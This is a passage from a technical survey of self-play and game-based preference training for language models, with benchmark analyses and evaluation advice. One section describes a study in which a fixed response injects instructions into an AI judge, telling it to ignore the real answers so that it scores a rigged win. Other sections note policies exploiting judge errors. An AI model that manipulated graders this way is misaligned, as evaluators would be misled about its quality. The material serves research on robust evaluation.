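|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Tulu 3 SFT) | 8.83 | 67.46 |
| Leader | 35.04 | 71.71 |
| Follower | 44.57 | 61.92 |
| Tulu 3 DPO | 33.37 | 75.23 |

Before training, the starting model scored 59.89 on IFEval in the Follower's role, so the drop seems to come from the two-turn format rather than the training. A developer could probably reduce the drop by using automatically checkable rewards, as Pásztor and colleagues suggest. None of the models compared were trained on the simultaneous game, so we can't tell from these results how much the turn order contributed.

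### Several criteria at once

A judge that combines criteria can create a cycle from consistent rankings, as when accuracy, brevity and tone play the part of Condorcet's three labelers. Averaging can also hide a cycle:

| Criterion | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Style | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 35% |

On the average, A beats everything and the problem looks solved. On accuracy alone, C still beats A.

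This kind of cycle can arise only from combining pairwise verdicts. If a judge instead scores each response on each criterion and adds the scores with fixed weights, the total may hide a conflict between criteria, but it is itself a score, and scores can't form a cycle. Zhang and colleagues blur the distinction between verdicts and scores in *Back to Blackwell* when they warn that the weighted scores of RLCF, an earlier checklist method, can produce intransitive preferences.

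#### The Blackwell winner

Their alternative keeps the criteria apart. A Blackwell winner, which Bhatia and others introduced in 2020, is a policy with the best guaranteed win rate when an adversary chooses both the rival and the criterion:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_k\;\min_{\pi'}\;P^k(\pi\succ\pi').$$

The guaranteed win rate may be far below one half. Suppose answer A always beats answer B on accuracy, and B always beats A on brevity. A policy that answers A with probability $q$, and B otherwise, wins $q/2$ of the time against A on accuracy and $(1-q)/2$ of the time against B on brevity. Choosing $q=\tfrac12$ gives the best guarantee, which is only 25%. A compromise answer that lost 60 to 40 to A on accuracy and to B on brevity, and did better in its other comparisons, would guarantee 40%.

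If the rival commits first, the policy can copy it and win exactly half the time on each criterion. The value is therefore 50% when the rival moves first and 25% when the policy does. Von Neumann's minimax theorem rules out such a difference in the single-criterion game, but David Blackwell showed in 1956 that the theorem fails for payoffs with several components. The usual proof that self-play works relies on the theorem, so it fails too.

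#### PROSPER

Zhang and colleagues restrain the rival with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ toward the reference, and call the solution a maximum-entropy Blackwell winner. The penalty gives the best rival a known form: it is the reference policy with extra weight on responses that beat the current model. A trainer can imitate it by reweighting samples from the reference, without training a second network. The policy's value on criterion $k$ becomes

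$$-\beta\log\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(-P^k(\pi\succ y')/\beta\big)\Big].$$

Their algorithm, PROSPER, has four steps per round.

1. The current model and the reference each answer every prompt, and the judge compares the answers on every checklist item.
2. The trainer computes the value above for each item and keeps the lowest one for that prompt.
3. Each response receives its win rate on that item, with more weight on the reference answers that do best against the current model.
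4. A REBEL-style regression fits the log-ratio gap between two responses to the difference in these win rates.

Under the theorem, at least one policy from the $T$ rounds has a value within about $\sqrt{1/T}+\sqrt{C\epsilon}$ of the best, where $\epsilon$ is the regression error and $C$ is the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises any response's probability above the reference. For a language model, $C$ can be extremely large. The rival in the experiments is also much weaker than the one in the theory, because the trainer reweights only two reference answers.

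Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with a 14-billion-parameter judge. On 100 held-out prompts, asking this judge about one checklist item at a time reduced cycles but didn't eliminate them. GPT-5-mini then judged the trained models:

| Method | Arena-Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval, 7B | Arena-Hard, 3B | AlpacaEval, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 12.8 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 11.6 |
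| PROSPER with one overall verdict | 44.2 | 38.2 | 22.9 | 7.4 |
| PROSPER with the reference as fixed opponent | 47.6 | 33.6 | 25.1 | 20.0 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 37.6 | 26.0 | 20.9 |

The AlpacaEval columns use the length-controlled rate. On Arena-Hard, most of the gain comes from separating the criteria, which doesn't require a game. Separating them adds 5.0 points at 7B and 3.1 at 3B, while the adversarial rival adds 1.6 and 0.9.

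The AlpacaEval results are less consistent. The version with one overall verdict is the best method at 7B but the worst at 3B, where it scores well below the starting model. RLCF's score of 17.2 comes from Zhang and colleagues' reimplementation. The checkpoint that RLCF's developers released scored 28.1, which reduces PROSPER's lead from 20 points to under 10.

### Risk, and equilibria without training

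A win rate is an average, so it is the same for a response that wins 60% of the time against every rival answer and one that always beats 60% of them and always loses to the rest. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* proposes *risk-sensitive preference games*, which replace the average with a measure that penalizes bad outcomes. For example, averaging over only the worst half of the match-ups gives the first response 60% and the second 20%. With a KL penalty, the equilibrium is still unique and the same for both players, so one model can still play itself. In the reported experiments, safety win rates improved with no significant loss in overall preference. The same construction can also protect minorities among annotators or prompt types.

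*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) samples $N$ answers from a model without changing its weights, has a judge compare every pair, solves the resulting game exactly and draws the reply from its equilibrium. This works with models available only through an API, and on Reddit summaries it matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model. Sixteen samples take 120 comparisons per prompt. If one sample beats all the others, a knockout would find it with 15 comparisons, so the remaining comparisons help only when the judge's preferences form a cycle. The method's error bound is $3\varepsilon C$, where $\varepsilon$ is the judge's error and $C$ is a coverage constant equal to one over the reference model's smallest response probability. For the 200-token response in the earlier example, $C$ is about $10^{105}$, and the theorem requires even more samples than that.

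### What the extra structure costs

Adding old checkpoints to the anchor takes little compute because the trainer only has to compute their log-probabilities once per round. A Follower doubles the number of answers the deployed model generates and lengthens its context. PROSPER multiplies the number of judge calls. With five queries per checklist item, a six-item checklist takes at least 30 calls for every pair.

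The gains from these methods were measured with AI judges and learned preference models, on policies with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The comparisons don't show whether any of the gains come from handling preference cycles that people actually share. Larger models may gain less from a trained Follower if they already revise their own answers well.

The case for keeping criteria separate is strongest, because checklist items often conflict and the simpler version with a fixed opponent achieves most of the gain on Arena-Hard. A trainer could start with that version and add the adversarial opponent only if it improves held-out results. A Follower is worth training for a product that already offers second drafts, provided that following exact instructions matters less there or the developer trains for it separately. A sensible test of MNPO would add one older checkpoint to the anchor in an INPO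 run and tune both methods equally.

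## Letting the model write its own prompts

Every method so far trains on a fixed list of prompts. The list becomes less useful as the model improves, because the model's samples for more and more prompts are about equally good, which makes it hard for the judge to prefer one. Asymmetric self-play lets the prompts change too. One player, the creator, writes prompts, and the other, the solver, answers them. Sukhbaatar and others used the idea in 2017 with two agents, where Alice set tasks for Bob. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes OpenAI's later version for robots that handle objects.

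This game determines which prompts the model trains on, and it would be just as useful if preferences were transitive and a single score captured them all. The solver can play the preference game on each new prompt or train with ordinary DPO. The mix of prompts matters because they share the network's parameters and a limited amount of training.

### Regret as a measure of a useful prompt

A creator that looks for the prompts with the lowest rewards will find impossible ones. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, use regret instead. Here regret means the reward the solver is missing on a prompt $x$, compared with the best possible policy $\pi^*$:

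$$\text{Regret}(x,\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)].$$

The minimax-regret objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_\phi\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\phi}\big[\text{Regret}(x,\pi)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the creator's distribution over prompts. An impossible prompt has little regret, because even the best policy does badly on it. An easy prompt has little regret because the solver already does well. (The paper prints the difference the other way round, which would reverse both players' goals, but the algorithm uses its absolute value.)

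### One round of eva

Ye and colleagues call their method eva, short for Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play. The offline version starts after an ordinary first round of preference training on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Each later round has four steps.

1. The solver writes six answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The prompt's informativeness is the highest reward minus the lowest.
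2. The trainer draws a quarter of the prompts, with probabilities proportional to their informativeness.
3. A language model rewrites each of these prompts four times in succession. Some instructions add constraints or reasoning steps, while others ask for a new prompt inspired by the old one. The new training set takes 80% of its prompts from the rewrites and 20% from the originals.
4. The solver answers the new prompts and trains on the best and worst answer to each, with DPO, SPPO or another preference loss.

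In this invented example, the solver always answers prompt A well, always answers prompt B badly, and is inconsistent on prompt C.

| Prompt | Rewards of six answers | Average | Highest minus lowest | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 5% |
| B | 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.13, 0.14, 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 7.5% |
| C | 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 87.5% |

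The trainer will nearly always choose C and rewrite it. An online version of eva updates the prompts after every small batch and scores each prompt by its highest reward minus its average reward. Under that scoring, these rewards would give C an 89% chance of being chosen.

#### How closely this follows the objective

The score only roughly approximates regret. Suppose a good answer to B would earn 0.80, but the solver never writes it. The true regret on B is then 0.67, while the regret on C can't exceed 0.50 if the maximum reward is 1. A creator that maximized regret would choose B, but eva almost never does. That may be sensible, since six bad answers give the solver little to learn from, but eva therefore lacks the worst-case guarantee of minimax regret.

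The creator doesn't learn either. It rewrites prompts using a fixed set of instructions, and the offline version trains on the rewrites without first checking that they are informative, so a rewrite of C could be as easy as A or as hopeless as B.

Ye and colleagues suggest that prompts with a wide spread also reduce the DPO loss the most. But DPO uses only the order of the two answers, not the size of the gap between them. A simpler explanation is that a wide gap makes the label more reliable. Another judge might easily reverse the order of A's best and worst answers, but probably wouldn't reverse C's.

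### What eva achieved

Ye and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it, which scored 41.3 on Arena-Hard before this training. They used ArmoRM as the reward model, except with SPPO, where they used PairRM. After one round of training on 10,000 prompts, they compared a second round using eva with a second round on 10,000 new prompts, mostly written by people. SimPO and ORPO are preference losses that don't need a reference policy.

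| Loss | Arena-Hard, first round | Second round with eva | Second round with new human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.1 | 59.8 |
| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.2 |

With DPO, a second round on new human prompts produces nearly all of the 8.5-point gain, so the gain can't be due to anything special about eva's prompts. Eva is still useful because a trainer who has run out of prompts can do about as well by rewriting old ones. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the eva round added only 0.3 to 2.2 points, and with DPO it did slightly worse than the round on human prompts.

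The online results are similar. Ye and colleagues trained a model with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers. The model scored 52.6 on Arena-Hard with 10,000 human prompts and 62.7 with 60,000. When eva expanded the same 10,000 prompts to 30,000, the model scored 62.4. A run on 30,000 human prompts would have been the natural comparison.

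Later rounds helped less. With DPO and 10,000 prompts per round, eva scored 60.1, 62.0 and 62.2 in successive rounds. Two rounds on new human prompts took the same starting model to 59.8 and then 61.2. With 20,000 prompts per round, the human-prompt runs fell from 53.2 to 46.8, while eva climbed to 61.4. The size of eva's advantage is hard to judge because the human-prompt baseline behaved so differently at the two prompt counts. Ye and colleagues offer only a conjecture to explain it, that training on fixed or unselected prompts makes the network less able to learn.

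The rewritten prompts also shifted toward mathematics and coding, but the model did not get much better at grade-school mathematics. In the DPO runs, its GSM8K score fell from 24.56 to 24.26 after the eva round.

#### Separating the score from the rewriting

Ye and colleagues repeated the second DPO round with different rules for choosing which prompts to rewrite:

| Rule for choosing prompts | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
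|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6 | 55.01 |
| At random | 57.5 | 53.43 |
| Highest minus lowest reward | 60.1 | 55.35 |
| Highest minus average reward | 60.0 | 56.01 |
| Average reward | 58.5 | 55.01 |
| Variance of rewards | 54.8 | 54.58 |
| Inverse of highest minus lowest | 52.3 | 53.84 |
| Highest minus lowest, without rewriting | 55.3 | 54.22 |

Rewriting randomly chosen prompts accounts for 5.9 points of the 8.5-point gain on Arena-Hard, and choosing prompts by their informativeness score adds the other 2.6. The run that inverted the score gained almost nothing, which is the best evidence that the score matters.

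The result for variance is hard to explain. The variance of six numbers always lies between a twelfth and a quarter of the squared spread, so the two rules should favor similar prompts, yet their scores differ by 5.3 points. Weighting by variance concentrates more on the prompts with the widest spreads, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because taking only the top-ranked prompts concentrates even more and scored 59.5. If the gap comes from variation between training runs, the 2.6-point advantage over random choice is also uncertain.

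Rewriting the selected prompts seems to add 4.8 points over selection alone. The control without rewriting trained only on the selected subset, which the model had already seen in the first round, so some of the difference may come from having more prompts or new ones. The style of rewriting mattered somewhat. Rewriting with instructions that asked for greater complexity gave a score of 60.6, while Self-Instruct, which generates variations independently of each other, gave 57.2.

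The appendix describes software that rewrites prompts with either Gemini 1.5 Pro or Gemma-2-9B-it. In any run that used Gemini, a model stronger than the one being trained wrote the prompts, so "self-play" applies only to the answers.

### Training the prompt writer

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, train the creator with reinforcement learning. Their objective is

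$$\max_\pi\min_\mu\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-R_{\text{div}}(x)\Big],$$

where $\mu$ is the creator's policy and $R_{\text{div}}$ is a bonus for prompts unlike earlier ones. They prove that the average policies of the two players approach an equilibrium, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. Without a term that rewards variety, the creator converges to a single prompt, the one with the lowest reward.

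A bonus for variety alone doesn't stop the creator from writing hopeless prompts. Suppose the bonus is the entropy of the creator's policy with a weight of 0.2, and the solver stays fixed. In the three-prompt example, the best creator would write B 85% of the time, C 13% and A 2%. Zheng and colleagues tested their method on harmful requests, where this problem matters less because a safe answer, such as a refusal, always exists.

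#### Language Self-Play

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles. Given a special instruction, the model writes a query as the Challenger, then answers it several times as the Solver. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that query, while the Challenger's advantage is higher for queries with a lower average. In the example, the Challenger's advantage is −0.40 for A, +0.39 for B and +0.02 for C, so training pushes the Challenger toward B, the prompt that eva nearly always skips.

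Kuba and colleagues found that this game could degenerate into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most queries in Python, regardless of the question. They therefore gave both players a second reward, a score of up to seven points from a frozen copy of the starting model. Each exchange earns points for qualities such as a clear instruction and a helpful answer. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

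They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and had GPT-4o compare the results with the original model on AlpacaEval:

| Training | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the Alpaca prompts | 40.9% |
| Self-play without the quality reward | 40.1% |
| Self-play with the quality reward | 40.6% |
| Alpaca prompts, then self-play without the quality reward | 40.0% |
| Alpaca prompts, then self-play with the quality reward | 43.1% |

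Self-play without any prompt data did about as well as training on Alpaca, a public set of instructions. It is less clear how much either method improved on the original model. Kuba and colleagues count ties separately and treat a win rate of one third as the level of an unchanged model, assuming it would win, tie and lose equally often against itself. But they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.01, so an unchanged model would mostly repeat its own answers and tie. Without the share of losses, a 40% win rate is difficult to interpret.

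Most of the final 2.2-point gain comes from the 80 open-ended questions in the Vicuna set, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, or about 14 more wins. The gain over all 805 questions is only about 18 wins.

#### A prompt and a hint

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, remove the judge as well. (This is not the team that developed the HRC judge.) A Proposer writes a question and a hint. A second model, the Generator, answers once without the hint and once with it, and DPO trains it to prefer the hinted answer. The Proposer's reward is the average drop per token in the log-probability of the unhinted answer $a$ when the hint $h$ is added to the question $q$:

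$$\delta=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log\pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\log\pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\Big],$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Huang and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is large only when the question is hard and the hint supplies something the Generator lacks. But a hint can change an answer without improving it. The hint "reply in French" would make an English answer extremely unlikely and earn a high reward. Their theorem requires the hinted answer to be better most of the time, and $\delta$ can't check that.

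Two penalties discourage long hints and near-duplicate questions. Huang and colleagues also train on only the half of the pairs with the lowest $\delta$, because they argue that the model learns more from small differences and that large ones can destabilize DPO. The eva method favors prompts with a wide gap, but that gap is a difference in quality, while $\delta$ measures how much the answer changes, so the two choices need not conflict. The filter made little difference. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the average over seven metrics was 34.96 with the lower half, 34.65 with all pairs and 34.04 with the upper half.

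After two rounds, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, while Qwen's fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. Averaged over all seven metrics, Llama gained 1.1 points and Qwen gained 1.5.

Training a prompt writer can also take a lot of compute, because scoring each new prompt requires several answers. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) reports 53,664 solver attempts for 30 training steps in tests on tasks with checkable answers. Its proposed method avoids these attempts by using a trained probe to estimate a task's value.

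### Prompts nobody can answer

After 1,000 iterations, one of the Challenger's sample prompts was to design a submarine that dives to 100 meters on a single 12-liter scuba tank. The Solver's response described this as probably impossible but still gave a design, based on the false claim that the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times that at sea level (it is about 11 times). By 1,500 iterations, the Challenger's prompts included one for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The quality rubric rewards clear instructions, so an impossible request can still score well if it is clear.

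A filter can remove such prompts before training. *SEIF* (2026) trains an Instructor that adds constraints to seed instructions and a Follower that tries to satisfy them. A frozen copy of the latest Follower rejects contradictory or invalid instructions, and another copy judges the answers. The filter improves as the Follower does, but it probably shares the Follower's weaknesses and may miss the same conflicts between constraints. Tasks with checkable answers allow a more reliable test. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a program has to run successfully before it can become a training task.

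Filtering prompts by the spread of their rewards removes those that always get bad answers, without an extra model. This works only if the reward model gives all the bad answers similar scores.

### When the spread is judge noise

Suppose six answers are equally good, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will exceed the lowest by about 0.25 on average. In the earlier example, a prompt with that gap would be six times as likely to be drawn as A, although the solver has nothing to learn from it. The trainer would then rewrite it into more prompts that the reward model scores inaccurately, and train on the answers with the largest scoring errors.

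Better reward models reduce this problem. When Ye and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with a 27-billion-parameter model, eva's length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 55.35 to 56.12. Arena-Hard barely changed, and MT-Bench fell from 8.90 to 8.75. With SPPO, a larger pairwise judge raised the Arena-Hard score from 58.9 to 60.2. In both tests, the new judge also labeled the training pairs, so the results don't show whether better prompt selection helped. Kuba and colleagues saw a clearer failure with an older reward model. Its scores rose during training for every method, but AlpacaEval results did not, and switching to a newer reward model solved the problem.

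Ye and colleagues treat the reward model as fixed and correct, but suggest retraining it as the prompts change. An easier safeguard would be to pick the best and worst answers with one reward model and measure the gap between their scores with another. If the two models' errors are independent, the measured gap between equally good answers averages zero. A bias shared by both models, such as a preference for longer answers, would still distort the gap.

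### Drift away from what users ask

Repeated rewriting makes prompts less like ordinary requests. One of eva's examples begins with "Write me the code for a distributed transaction manager". The first rewrite opens with "Craft a suite of syntax", a phrase few programmers would use, and the fourth asks for a flowchart and a Java program for managing microservices. Kuba and colleagues found that self-play lowered performance on Koala, a set of queries typical of chatbot users, which they attribute to the structured style of the Challenger's prompts.

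Mixing in original prompts is the simplest remedy for drift. In online eva, half of each batch came from the human prompts until those ran out. Raising or lowering the share of rewritten prompts by 25 percentage points changed the Arena-Hard score by at most 1.3 points. This result is weak evidence about drift, because Arena-Hard consists of difficult prompts and its score might not fall if answers to ordinary prompts got worse.

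*INFUSER* (2026) computes the direction in which the solver's weights should move to improve its performance on a target set of questions. It then rewards the prompt writer for questions whose training updates move the weights in the same direction. The method was built for reasoning tasks with right-or-wrong rewards. For preference training, a developer could use recent user requests as the target set, though the judge's biases would then affect the target direction as well. The developer could check whether the generated prompts still help with what users ask by testing the model on real requests kept out of both training and prompt selection.

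## Testing whether a reported gain is real

Testing on held-out user requests can check whether a trained model still handles ordinary use, but a good score doesn't show that self-play caused the improvement. Most results so far come from one training run per method, with an AI judge comparing the outputs. Under those conditions, a score can also rise because the answers got longer, the baseline was weak or one run was lucky.

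### Six checks

1. Score the final models with a judge that played no part in training. Otherwise a model that exploits the training judge's errors can pass for a better one. The rule also applies to choosing settings and checkpoints. Wu and colleagues tuned SPPO, DPO and IPO to raise their win rates according to PairRM, the same training judge that ranked the final IPO model above SPPO's.
2. Control for length and style, so that padding and formatting don't pass for quality. AlpacaEval's length control fits a regression to the verdicts and estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. A trainer can add the number of headings and list items to such a regression, or compare only those pairs of answers that are about equally long.
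3. Run iterative DPO with the same prompts, number of samples, judge and tuning effort. Without this baseline, the game gets credit for gains that come from training on fresh responses. Equal tuning means trying equally many settings for each loss, because the same penalty weight can move two losses by very different amounts.
4. Repeat the training with several random seeds. One good run doesn't establish that the method is better.
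5. Test mathematics, knowledge and instruction following before and after training, and report each score separately. Otherwise a model that has traded accuracy for a pleasing style looks like a pure improvement.
6. Train a rival against the final policy. A policy that beats three or four chosen opponents isn't necessarily close to an equilibrium.

Benchmark scores vary with the choice of test prompts and with the training run, and adding prompts reduces only the first kind of variation. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with plain DPO. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs. With that much spread, two runs of the same method would differ by about 2.6 points on average.

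Trainers also need to confirm that changing the seed changes the run. Li found that the training code never passed its seed to the component that orders the data, so three DPO runs with different seeds all scored exactly 51.18%. After the fix, three runs averaged 49.08%, so the original score was about two points too high.

#### Estimating exploitability

For the sixth check, the trainer freezes the final policy and trains a rival model to beat its answers, using the same judge as before. Training one rival from the SFT model and another from the final policy helps, since they may expose different weaknesses. The trainer picks the best rival on one set of prompts and measures its win rate on another, because measuring on the first set would overstate it.

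If the rival wins 62% of the time, the duality gap is at least $2\times0.62-1=0.24$. A rival that wins only 51% of the time is harder to interpret, because a better search might have found a stronger one. The trainer should therefore put the same effort into training a rival against the iterative DPO model. If that model is much easier to beat than the self-play model, the game method has produced the kind of robustness it is meant to provide.

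A second judge should also score the rival. If the rival wins 62% of comparisons under the training judge but 45% under the second, its wins probably come from an error in the training judge. If the method is meant to solve the game with a KL penalty, the rival's payoff has to include the penalties. Otherwise, the intended pull toward the reference would count as a failure.

### SPPO's lead over three DPO runs

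The published SPPO results show how much a lead can depend on the baseline. The final SPPO model, trained from Mistral-7B, has a length-controlled win rate of 28.53% on AlpacaEval 2.0. With 805 prompts, the standard error of that score is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.285\times0.715}{805}}\approx 1.6\text{ points}.$$

The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points if their errors are independent.

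| DPO baseline | Its win rate | SPPO's lead | Lead divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' third round | 22.30 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| Wu and colleagues' best round | 24.23 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Snorkel's public checkpoint | 26.39 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

These figures are approximate because the calculation counts every verdict as a win or a loss and ignores the uncertainty in the length adjustment. The models also answer the same prompts, so their errors partly cancel when their scores are compared. Even if the correlation between their verdicts were 0.5, the lead over Snorkel would be only 1.4 standard errors.

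In the third-round comparison, both methods have had the same amount of training. The best-round comparison is fairer to DPO, because an engineer who saw the score falling would have kept the earlier checkpoint. Snorkel's model is the hardest of the three baselines to beat, since a separate team built it to make DPO work well. Wu and colleagues copied that team's starting model, prompts, data split and judge, yet their own final DPO model scored 4.1 points lower. Two DPO models trained with nearly the same recipe therefore differ by almost twice as much as SPPO and Snorkel's model do.

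Most of SPPO's lead over Snorkel also depends on the length adjustment. Snorkel's answers are 26% longer than SPPO's, and the raw win rates differ by only 0.8 points. Penalizing Snorkel for length may well be right, but the comparison then tests the adjustment as much as the training method.

On MT-Bench, SPPO leads Snorkel by 0.01 points out of ten. If scores have a standard deviation of two points across questions, the average over the benchmark's 80 questions has a standard error of about 0.22. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, SPPO leads by 2.6 points, or about one standard error by the same rough calculation.

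#### A clearer advantage in mathematics

The capability tests favor SPPO more strongly. The table gives GSM8K scores and the average of the six tests on the first Open LLM Leaderboard.

| Model | GSM8K | Six-test average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.93 | 65.74 |
| DPO, third round | 32.30 | 64.52 |
| IPO, third round | 37.45 | 64.72 |
| Snorkel | 36.77 | 66.31 |
| SPPO, third round | 42.68 | 66.40 |

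Both DPO models lost accuracy on GSM8K, while SPPO did not. The benchmark has 1,319 problems, so SPPO's 5.9-point lead over Snorkel is about three standard errors. This is better evidence for SPPO than its AlpacaEval lead, because the score depends on correct answers instead of an AI judge's preferences. But it comes from one run per method, and some of the decline could reflect answers in a format that the grader didn't accept. A DPO run stopped at the same KL divergence from the starting model as SPPO would show whether SPPO's loss preserves mathematical accuracy or SPPO just changed the model less.

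Snorkel's row also shows why averages aren't enough. Its six-test average rose by 0.6 points while its GSM8K score fell by 5.2.

#### Where SPPO's gain came from

Wu and colleagues also ran two experiments that help explain the gain. In the first, the starting model, before any SPPO training, wrote 16 answers to each prompt and PairRM picked the best. This raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 17.11% to 22.45%, nearly half the gain from three rounds of SPPO. Much of the improvement was therefore available by choosing among the starting model's answers, although generating 16 answers for every reply takes far more compute.

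In the second experiment, they estimated each response's win rate from only the chosen winner and loser instead of all five samples. The final length-controlled win rate was 28.26%, compared with 28.53%. A better estimate of the game's payoff made no measurable difference to this score. (The raw win rate did fall, from 31.02% to 28.22%, and the answers were about 9% shorter.)

### Weaknesses of the benchmarks

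AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo both to write the reference answers and to judge the comparisons. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of human users, and according to *NILE* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning data, length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation with it to 0.98. But a correlation across many models of very different quality can be high even if the benchmark can't separate two fine-tuned versions of one model.

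Training against an AI judge can also make scores on this benchmark an unreliable guide to a model's quality. SPPO's small Llama model had already outscored a much larger model, and the S-SPPO version scored 41.0%, compared with 40.5% for Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model in early 2024.

#### Models that ignore the question

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", which return the same text whatever the question, on three benchmarks that use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

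| Benchmark | Test prompts | Best null model | Best verified model before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 805 | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 80 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Simple pleas for a high rating won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful attack copied the layout of the judge's own instructions. It told the judge to ignore the earlier answers, then supplied a fake question and two empty answers. Because both were empty, the judge tended to pick the first, and the attackers had arranged the labels so that this choice counted as a win for them whichever order the judge saw the real answers in.

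This text alone achieved a length-controlled win rate of 76.8% on AlpacaEval. Adding a meaningless prefix, found by random search on ten public instructions without using the test prompts, raised that to 86.5%. The raw win rate with the prefix was only 76.9%, so length control inflated the result by giving extra credit to a short, useless answer.

Nothing suggests that SPPO or competing methods involve this kind of cheating. But preference training also optimizes for whatever its judge rewards, and it uses far more queries to the judge than the attack on AlpacaEval did. One round of SPPO, with five responses to each of 20,000 prompts, involves about 200,000 pairs, while the attack used 384 search steps with ten instructions each.

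A trainer can test a judge by giving it the same answer to every prompt, and then by giving it good answers paired with the wrong prompts. Both kinds of answer should lose nearly every comparison. A judge that fails either test isn't worth using, though passing both doesn't rule out subtler biases.

#### MT-Bench and the first Open LLM Leaderboard

MT-Bench has too few questions to separate similar models. The best verified score was already near nine out of ten in 2024, so strong models have little room to improve. The judge also scores each answer on its own, so two slightly different answers can receive the same score.

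The first Open LLM Leaderboard scores models against fixed answers, so they can't gain points by appealing to a judge's preferences. But five of its six tests are multiple-choice and scored by the probabilities the model gives to the options, so they don't test how well it writes. Scores on some of them also barely change with this kind of training. After Li trained a model on mathematics with six different methods, its average over three of the multiple-choice tests (ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) varied by only 0.47 points between methods.

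Hugging Face ran the first leaderboard from 2023 to 2024, then replaced it with one that used harder tests. Wang and colleagues evaluated SPACE on tests from both. AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and the original Arena-Hard were still in use in 2026. Chen and colleagues evaluated S-SPPO on all three, keeping the original Arena-Hard to match SPPO's setup.

These benchmarks can still help compare models trained from the same starting point, but they provide little information about how a model compares with current assistants, because their reference answers come from older models. AlpacaEval uses answers from a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and Arena-Hard uses answers from a March 2023 version of GPT-4.

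Human votes would be more convincing for close comparisons, but Zheng and colleagues note that a new model typically needs weeks or months to collect enough of them on Chatbot Arena. A private test can be much smaller. If people truly prefer the new model 60% of the time, about 200 blind comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. If the true rate is 55%, the same chance of detection requires about 800.

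### How SPIN's gains held up

In the original experiment, four rounds of SPIN raised the six-test leaderboard average by 5.0 points. The two later re-runs started from the same model but used different sets of tests. Their best gains were 3.4 and 2.6 points, and both averages fell after the third round.

In the SPACE experiments, Wang and colleagues also ran SPIN on Mistral-7B without SFT. Averaging only the six tests from the original SPIN paper gives this picture:

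| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-test average | 59.41 | 59.78 | 59.56 | 60.91 | 60.02 | 59.95 |
| GSM8K | 37.68 | 38.29 | 32.85 | 40.26 | 34.87 | 34.70 |

The best round gained 1.5 points and the last only 0.5. SPIN was meant to follow SFT, so this isn't a strict replication. The researchers were also proposing a replacement for SPIN, so they may have had little reason to tune it.

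The GSM8K scores fell by more than five points, rose by more than seven, then fell by five again. Sampling error on that test is only about 1.3 points, so either the training was unstable or the model kept changing how it formatted its answers. Someone who stopped after two rounds would conclude that SPIN harms mathematics, but a third round would reverse that conclusion.

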